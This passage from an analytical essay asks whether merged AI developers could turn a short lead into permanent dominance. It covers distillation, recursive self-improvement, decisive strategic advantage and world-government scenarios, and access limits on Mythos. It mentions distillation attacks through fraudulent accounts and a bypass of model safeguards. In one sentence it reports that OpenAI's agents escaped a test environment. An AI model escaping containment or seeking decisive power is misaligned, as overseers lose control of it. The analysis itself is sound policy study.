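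**Open weights** let outsiders adapt a published model instead of paying to train one from scratch, and study how its makers built it. OpenAI and Google have sometimes released open-weight models, and merged developers could stop doing so, but most of the best ones come from Chinese companies. Those companies might stop for their own reasons, and Alibaba has already been moving towards closed models. Meta, once the most vocal supporter of open weights, has changed its mind more than once.

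**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains on the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek openly used its own R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba this way. Distillation can bring a smaller model close to the stronger one, but it works much less well for very small models. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%.

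In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs to train their own models without permission. The three had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI has made similar accusations against Chinese companies, as Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports. Google says someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its methods of reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. These accusations come from competitors and don't establish how much the Chinese models gained.

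Epoch AI estimates that distillation probably lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute, though not ten times less. The saving can be far larger on a single narrow benchmark. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and notes that developers still need to do much of the trial-and-error training themselves.

In April 2026 the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded to distillation attempts by starting to share information about them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Competition law restricts even this modest cooperation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the companies have been cautious because the government's 2014 statement on sharing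 information about cyberattacks doesn't cover details that could reveal a company's business or affect its prices.

The pact's members will find it hard to make the pact work while they sell to the public. Anthropic had already barred Chinese companies from using Claude, but they apparently gained access through thousands of accounts that seemed to belong to other customers. Developers can hide a model's reasoning and watch for suspicious patterns, but those patterns are hard to tell apart from ordinary use, because businesses also send many questions and keep the answers.

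**Staff who change employers** take with them knowledge that never gets into a paper, including which experiments failed. But people also move to the leading developers, which pay better. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. A merged company could pay people to stay, though the merger would also push some out.

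**Theft** is the only route that can eliminate the lag, because the thief gets the model itself. When Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted them publicly within about a week. A combination that shut off the legal routes would make stealing more attractive. But stolen weights are of limited use without the chips to run them, and the thief can't learn from them how to build the next model.

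**Algorithmic progress** lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an estimate that this requirement halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Other estimates go as high as a factor of 60 a year.

The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. The estimate of 2.8 is based on how well models predict text, and it covers the years before reasoning models. Higher estimates tend to come from finding the model that reaches a certain score on a set of questions with the least compute, so they also count gains from better training data, distillation and practice for the test. The estimates also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI's data show that in December 2024, 21 months after the original GPT-4 came out, DeepSeek-V3 beat it with about a sixth of the compute,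 which implies a factor of at least 2.9 a year. But Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that R1 took a tenth of the compute of o1. If developers could repeat that every four months, the yearly factor would be an implausibly high 1,000.

The higher estimates may be fair for a follower that can study and query the leaders' models, but a follower that loses that access should expect something nearer the lower estimates, or perhaps below them. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with few chips can test few ideas, and Epoch AI doubts that such companies will out-invent richer ones.

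### Is AI a natural monopoly?

If a single company could supply AI more cheaply than several, the market might end up with only one supplier even without a merger. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Suppose it costs F to train a model and c to answer each question. One company can answer Q questions for F + cQ, while two companies that each train a model together spend 2F + cQ. The second F is wasted unless the second model is different or better.

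*Neural Network Effects*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, summarises why the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra think the AI industry could become concentrated. Training costs are rising quickly, and one model can serve many industries, so a large company can spread the cost over more sales. Early leaders have also secured much of the scarce compute, data and talent. Customers get used to one system and supply data that may improve it. A leader could eventually use its AI to develop the next one faster, and might then be impossible to catch. Korinek and Vipra did not claim that this had happened. In October 2024 they counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, and competition was so strong that the leaders were reportedly barely covering their running costs.

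Goldstein and Salib, who teach philosophy and law, argue that companies close behind the leaders will keep the market open. Capability rises slowly with compute, so a company that spends far less can still produce a model that is nearly as good. The cost of reaching any given level of capability also keeps falling. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so whoever built the first line would soon face a competitor with much lower costs.

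They also don't think training costs are high compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run it and $13 billion in revenue for 2025. The $8 billion left after running costs would pay for eight training runs, so this market could afford some duplication. They expect data from users to matter little, because developers now improve models mainly by setting them problems with answers that a computer can check. Customers may also want several models, such as one for programming and another for mathematics.

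Their figure for fixed costs is too low because it leaves out most of the experiments that a developer must run before the final training run. DeepSeek's $5 million figure has the same problem. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published cost also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did. But repeating it doesn't help a company that wants to lead rather than copy V3. Fixed costs also rise as developers' revenue grows, because they spend more on compute, so a bigger market doesn't necessarily have room for more leaders.

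The record since 2024 suggests that both sides are partly right. Very few companies can afford to compete for first place, as Korinek and Vipra would expect, but a larger group follows a few months behind, as Goldstein and Salib would expect. How far the leaders can shut outsiders out depends on what the outsiders need. A hospital that wants help with its paperwork can use a model that is six months old, but a government defending its networks against attackers who have the newest model may find that six months is too far behind.

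### What if the leaders stopped publishing and selling?

All these lags come from a period when leaders sold their best models, or something close to them, to almost anyone. Followers may keep up only because leaders sell them this access. Epoch AI concedes that a leader could keep its most powerful models for itself or for selected customers, which would make distillation much harder.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what would change. Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the followers, meaning compute multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. The followers' compute grows by a factor g each year and their efficiency by a factor a. The time they need to reach the leader's present level, in years, is

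ln R / ln(g × a)

Korinek and Vipra estimate that compute in frontier models grows 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's tenfold compute gap gives R = 10, which falls to 3.3 if distillation cuts the compute followers need by a factor of three. If followers can sustain the same 4.1-fold growth and efficiency triples each year, which is close to the low estimate, the lag is about six months. This is close to what Epoch AI and AISI measured, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement may be luck.

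| What the leaders do | R | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sell their best models, so that followers can distil them | 3.3 | 6 months |
| Stop selling | 10 | 11 months |
| Also keep secret methods that triple their efficiency | 30 | 16 months |
| Also merge, pooling the compute of three equal developers | 90 | 22 months |

The objection is partly right. Without sales and publications, the lag might double or triple, but it would not become indefinite, because the followers would still have their own chips and researchers. The calculation leaves out theft and staff moves, which would shorten the lag, but it also assumes that isolated followers keep improving their methods at the old rate. If their efficiency only doubled each year, the lag would be 26 months instead of 22.

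The extra time would cost the leaders a lot of money. They rely on customers and investors to finance their chips, and a developer that sold nothing would lose the revenue that justifies the spending. It could sell only older models, but followers could distil those. It could also sell only to customers it trusted, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos, but its market would be smaller.

A combination would also need nearly every strong developer to stop selling at once. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew their best models while Meta went on selling Muse, Chinese developers could distil Muse. Learning from a model perhaps two months behind the best would delay them far less than having no model to learn from. Meta would gain the customers the other three turned away and could spend the revenue on catching up.

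The calculation depends most on how fast the followers' compute grows. If they could get no more chips, the 22 months would become about four years. American export controls already hold back Chinese developers, and Epoch AI thinks the compute gap could widen over the next two or three years as American companies finish their huge new data centres. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and they may eventually make enough of their own.

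## Could a short lead become permanent?

A combination that stopped selling its best models might get a year or two ahead of everyone else. Whether that lead could become permanent depends on how much can change in that time. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make better AI (quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

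If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple what developers get out of it each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer with a four-month lead then has about 2.5 times (15^(1/3)) as much effective compute as its follower. If progress ran ten times as fast and the lead were still four months, the leader would have about 8,300 times as much (15^(10/3)).

That figure is probably too high even for a tenfold acceleration, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. If methods improved ten times as fast but compute still grew fivefold a year, a four-month lead would amount to a factor of about 67.

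These factors measure ability only indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of how much extra effective compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that estimate, a factor of 2.5 corresponds to about 6 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and Muse Spark. A factor of 67 corresponds to about 27 points and a factor of 8,300 to about 59, if the relationship holds that far beyond the models anyone has tested.

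All of this assumes that the follower stays four months behind when progress speeds up, which is the main point in dispute.

### Kokotajlo's argument, and his mistake

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". On that view, many projects would advance together, trading with and stealing from one another, so none would get far enough ahead to dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast but gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

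He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If events move 10 to 100 times as fast, he argued, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as 30 years was then.

No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, partly because secrets leaked. England tried to keep its industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could guard its secrets better, since it has far fewer people than a country and has to keep them for only a few years. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union didn't build its first bomb until four years after the United States.

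In his model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secrets. The project with the most secrets has the most to work with, so it makes new discoveries and adds to its secrets fastest. It can extend its lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world.

Critics pointed out that a company that keeps its inventions secret can't sell them to fund more research, so it depends on investors. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year might not be able to three years later. A government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project, so the objection applies mainly to companies. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think a company could.

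Another objection was that an AI project would start out too small. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double almost 17 times to match it. The countries in Kokotajlo's examples started out much larger relative to the world economy. Superior technology also depends on supplies. One critic argued that if the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, its tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have produced enough.

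Kokotajlo later found a more serious flaw in his argument that his critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the world discovers 100 useful ideas a year, a leader with 100 secret ones is a year ahead. If the world starts discovering 1,000 a year, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

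If every project made all its own discoveries, followers would speed up just as the leader did, only later, and would stay the same amount of time behind. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, followers get most of the speedup at the same time as the leader, and the time gap shrinks.

Faster progress reduces both the lead a project needs and the lead it has, which undoes much of the historical argument. If a company starts with secrets worth one year of progress at the ordinary pace, they are still worth about one year at that pace after everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo's examples required a lead of 30 such years.

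He didn't abandon the idea completely. He thought a company would probably still gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thought a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

### Does innovation come from one place?

In the 2008 debate, Robin Hanson argued, in effect, that no company would have such a large share. He thinks innovation consists mostly of many small improvements made by different people in different places, and that single breakthroughs rarely matter much. He also expected capable AI to depend more on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge than on one brilliant design. A project that cut itself off would have to replace all the improvements it used to get from others.

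The history of language models mostly supports Hanson. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a design from Google, DeepSeek then learned from OpenAI, and the leading company has changed repeatedly.

But one company might have many sources of innovation if AI systems did the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) estimates that a single developer's compute could run at least the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. The leading companies now employ thousands. Twenty-two people wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

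A merger would put even more of this artificial workforce in one place. But outsiders would have artificial researchers too, and a million copies of one model may have similar ideas. Hanson's argument is also stronger outside software, where improvements come from factories, hospitals and farms that no AI developer owns.

### Outgrowing everyone else

The country that leads in AI might be able to make its lead permanent without secret weapons or a war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether it could grow until everyone else's economy was tiny by comparison.

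This can't happen if all economies grow at the same steady rate. If one economy is eight times the size of another and both double every 30 years, it will always be eight times as large. But Davidson thinks growth could accelerate once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

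A simple equation for this kind of growth is

dY/dt = Y²

where Y is the size of an economy. An economy twice as large then grows at twice the rate. If it starts at size Y₀, its size at time t is Y₀/(1 − Y₀t). The table compares economies that start at 1 and 0.8.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
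| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

The leader becomes infinitely large at time 1. No real economy can do that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Land, energy, materials or how fast machines can build other machines would eventually limit growth.

The follower reaches every size 0.25 units of time after the leader. It gets to 10, for instance, at time 1.15 instead of 0.9. The ratio between their sizes grows enormously, although the follower never falls further behind in time. Once the leader runs into physical limits, the follower catches up 0.25 later. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use that interval to take something the follower can't get afterwards.

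Davidson suggests a country might make its lead permanent by claiming the resources of space, which far exceed Earth's, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that already had 90% of the world's output might claim most of the rest of the solar system before others could get there. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 60% of those resources.

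Trade makes it harder to outgrow the world. Two followers of size 0.8 that traded freely would act like one economy of size 1.6 and outgrow the leader. A country or group of allies therefore needs more than half of world output to start with. The United States has about 25%, and with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a comparable gain could take the American share to about 70%.

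No country makes everything it needs, either. The United States, for example, would struggle to replace the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. But if the leader's output fell to a third and the follower's only to a half, the economies in the table would start at 0.33 and 0.4, and the follower would pull away.

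Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. Copying an invention is easier than making it, which is partly why Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. Their systems might show workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

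He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led group of allies that outgrows authoritarian countries by extending today's chip export controls. A merger of AI developers would remove one obstacle, because a single seller has no domestic competitor to undercut it.

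Members of such a group might worry about being shut out next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them, though the record of cartels suggests this wouldn't be easy.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes how much would leak. The commenter argues that once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or maybe months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. But this assumes the leader can stop its AI systems from passing on secrets, and OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test environment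 in July 2026.

A company would find all this much harder than a country. Davidson supposes that a company with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. The company would overtake the rest of the world only if its capital doubled every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about a year after AGI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the company's chances were better than this implied, because AI that had already improved itself greatly would be more capable than the first AGI, but he still thinks the company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world.

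### Could the winning project become a government?

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill considers a political route from a short lead to a permanent one. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and the simplest choice is to give the project's board the final say. If the AGI then quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board will control systems that might automate almost the entire economy, build an army or disarm other countries without bloodshed. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. Whether to give power back, for example by publishing the weights, would be the project's own decision.

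A short lead could become permanent only if AI progress is very fast, continues long enough and stays inside the project. MacAskill says only that nobody can rule this out. A private company is the least likely to gain a permanent lead, because its government has far more force, can watch what the company is doing and can take it over. If a government runs the project, other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless they receive a copy of the model's weights.

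A group of governments that included the main chip suppliers would be harder to threaten, so the kind of joint project MacAskill favours would also be one of the best placed to dominate everyone else. He therefore proposes that democracies run the project under an agreement with an expiry date, and that outsiders get large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Each member's share of the votes would be fixed, since a country might otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

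The weak point is the step from superintelligence to control of the physical world. Building an army takes factories, and a project that can't double its factories every month may not finish before others react. As Chan and colleagues point out, even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments, obtaining special materials and getting regulatory approval all take time. A project might avoid most of that delay by persuading people who already control armies to support it.

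### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI systems now do much more of the research that produces their successors. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly to make the whole ten times as fast. The amount of code is an even worse guide to progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

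Cunningham and colleagues try to work out when the process would sustain itself, meaning that capability would keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- How much extra research effort improves algorithms. They put this at about 1, because effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
- How much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort.
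- How strongly better algorithms raise the index. They put this at about 6.5.

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1, because each round of improvement is then larger than the last. For that to happen, each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5). Reported gains since coding agents appeared suggest about 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms then eventually leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to about 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI is making progress faster, but the effect of each improvement dies away.

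The 9% is very uncertain because it relies on what engineers report about their own productivity. It also appears to be rising. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. In a note for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), two of that group, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call their estimate a first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

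Developers might not notice when they cross the threshold at which AI progress sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, like the reproduction number for infections, that is above 1 when each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation. The number can rise above 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1. So neither the steady release of new models in late 2026 nor the lack of a sudden jump shows whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself.

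Chan and colleagues consider what might happen if AI did all the research. Past data from three areas of AI suggest that doubling research effort would more than double the relevant measure of progress. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, on a scale where anything above 1 means acceleration. If this pattern held and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and developers would make a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

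Other bottlenecks might well prevent an explosion in AI progress. A large training run can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If those experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. AI can check its own work in programming and mathematics, but advances in biology may still depend on slow laboratory tests.

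An acceleration could also be real but short. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this because AI will probably help much more with some parts of research than with others. A spurt could put one developer far ahead for a while, but followers would catch up when it ended.

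All this makes a large acceleration in the next few years plausible, but it is not yet visible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes fully autonomous self-improvement as "not inevitable" but possibly closer than most institutions are ready for.

### Would followers speed up too?

If the leader's progress became ten times as fast, its rivals would probably speed up as well, but perhaps later or by less. The table shows how much this would matter four months after the leader speeds up, starting from a four-month lead and effective compute growing 15-fold a year.

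| What the followers do | Leader's effective compute compared with theirs | How far behind they are |
|---|---|---|
| Become ten times as fast at the same moment | 2.5 times | 12 days |
| Become ten times as fast a month later | 19 times | 40 days |
| Become five times as fast at the same moment | 225 times | 5 months |
| Become ten times as fast only after four months | 8,300 times | 4 months |

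The first row is roughly what would happen if the leader sold its research AI to everyone. Companies already sell coding agents to competitors' engineers, and a follower using the leader's best tools would get most of the same acceleration. The last row would require the leader to keep those tools to itself and the followers to gain nothing from their own AI until it reached the level at which the leader took off.

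Followers would probably start to benefit earlier than that, since AI becomes more helpful to research gradually as it improves. If each point on Epoch AI's index adds 9% to research productivity, a six-point lead makes the leader's researchers about 1.7 times as productive as the follower's, or about 2.3 times at the 15% threshold. The leader would have a large advantage, but the follower would still be speeding up.

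Differences in compute would matter more than they do now if AI did the research. A developer with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many AI researchers and test more of their ideas. Losing some of its best people to Meta might hardly slow a merged developer. The greater importance of compute is probably the best reason to think the next few years could be less competitive than the last few.

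Theft would become more valuable for the same reason. Today, a thief who steals a model's weights doesn't learn how to build the next model. If the stolen model were a good AI researcher, it could help the thief build one, provided the thief had enough chips. Kokotajlo expects spying to speed up less than research, because spying still depends partly on people, who have to get hired, win trust and copy files. He thinks this difference makes a decisive lead more likely than in past technological revolutions, but he is unsure whether it outweighs the tendency of leads to shrink as everyone speeds up.

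The leader could also try to stop its competitors from speeding up. Davidson suggests that a company with a brief monopoly might buy most of the world's AI chips, since better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip and outbid its rivals. It could also lobby for rules that favor it, or sabotage them with cyberattacks. A few months could be enough to start all of these, but chip suppliers and governments would have time to notice.

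## What could a combined developer withhold from others?

A combined developer could refuse to sell its own models whenever it liked. Stopping outsiders from building models would be harder, because other companies make the chips and governments decide where they may go.

### Access to models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use such flaws to break into banks or power grids, so Anthropic wanted the people who maintain the software to repair it first.

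Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay. Nobody could buy access without Anthropic's approval.

Most of these organisations were American. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere lobbied for access, or at least for a report on what Anthropic had found, according to VietNamNet's *Thêm 150 tổ chức tại 15 quốc gia*, citing the Financial Times. Until shortly before June, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only organisation outside the United States known to have the model.

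On 2 June, after several weeks of discussion with its partners and the American government, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to its Mythos model. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries, but no country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The reported recipients included Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. These organisations could use the model to look for flaws, but Anthropic kept the weights.

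Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most one in a thousand of that number. Anthropic said it did not expand access faster because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It also expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, so it was trying to gain time for repairs.

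In October, Anthropic loosened the restriction by opening its most capable models to security professionals who apply and qualify, with three levels of access. A combined developer that wanted to exclude outsiders permanently would have no reason to do this.

In *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), published on the competition-policy site ProMarket, Madhavi Singh argues that the project may break American antitrust law. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could, and the security company CrowdStrike got a model that its smaller rivals did not. Members also share technical information, and their "best practices" could become standards that newcomers struggle to meet. Singh suspects the model's danger may be exaggerated, as it was when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and the large-scale harm it had warned of never came. She wants the Justice Department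 to review the arrangement, including how long the exclusivity lasts.

The suspicion looks weaker for Mythos than it did for GPT-2, because Britain's institute tested the model independently and found that it could carry out attacks that might take human experts days. Singh's legal argument also has a gap, because American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, and Anthropic seems to have decided by itself whom to admit. Competitors that jointly refuse to supply someone face much greater legal risk, so the argument would apply with more force to a pact in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided together who could use their models. A full merger would avoid that risk, since the merged developer would be one company, but the merger itself would first have to be allowed under merger law.

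Other developers have also restricted their models without needing a merger or a pact. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted initial access to it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

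### Cutting off a competitor

OpenAI's dispute with the programming-tool company Cursor was about business as well as safety. Cursor let its users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposing 12 November as the date, and would not provide it with any future OpenAI models.

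OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Elon Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. A developer worried about distillation has good reason to cut off a competitor, but doing so also makes the competitor's product less attractive.

OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor probably did little damage. Its models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic promised to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that users could still reach OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI account or OpenAI's programming extension.

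Refusing to sell puts strong pressure on a customer only when every good supplier refuses at once. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have made the cut-off much more serious, because Cursor would have lost Claude as well. But Cursor would still have had Grok and open-weight models as well as its own, and these may be good enough for many programmers.

### When the government switched off a model

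The American government imposed the widest exclusion so far. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for all customers because it had no quick way to tell Americans from foreigners.

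Officials acted after an American company warned them that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. These included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to the Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

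This was a new use of export law. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the software stayed where it was. Mayer Brown notes that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the order went beyond the law.

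Even so, the order took effect within hours, before a court could decide whether it was legal. A combined developer based in the United States could face similar orders. It might promise models to a friendly country and have to cut it off the same day.

### Who controls the chips?

AI laboratories don't make chips. They depend on a long chain of suppliers, several of which would be very hard to replace.

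ASML, a Dutch company, sells the only machines that can print the finest patterns on today's most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips and pays TSMC to make them. These chips need very fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Other companies build the chips into servers, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon install the servers in data centres and rent them to AI developers.

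| Link in the chain | Main companies | What a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would control |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | Nothing |
| Chip factories | TSMC | Nothing |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nothing |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Google's designs |
| Data centres | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Google's own, and whatever the others own or have rented |
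| AI models | The frontier developers | Its own models |

Google accounts for most of what the merged developer would control. It designs its own AI chips and owns data centres, though it depends on outside factories to make the chips. A merger of only OpenAI and Anthropic would rent a great deal of computing power but control hardly any of the supply.

The merged developer could try to buy the supply instead. Large companies already reserve chips and electricity years ahead, which leaves less for everyone else, whether or not they intend it. An opinion article in the Financial Express describes a deal in which Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and may invest up to $25 billion. The deal also includes more than $100 billion of spending on cloud services. The article argues that such deals leave Indian startups short of computing power and dependent on a few foreign suppliers.

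But the merged developer would have to buy nearly all the world's AI computing power to get very far ahead. Suppose it held 90% and outsiders pooled the other 10%. If effective compute grew about 12-fold a year on both sides, the outsiders would be less than 11 months behind. If it held 99%, the gap would be about 22 months. Outsiders that failed to pool their chips would be further behind, but a country or a large company might still have enough for one serious project.

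Suppliers also have good reasons to refuse. If Nvidia sold almost everything to one customer, that customer could soon dictate the price. Nvidia would rather have many customers competing for its chips, which may be one reason Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, opposed the laboratories' plan for a standards body. A sudden rush of orders would also raise prices and encourage other companies to make more chips, although new factories take years to build.

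### How countries share the computing power

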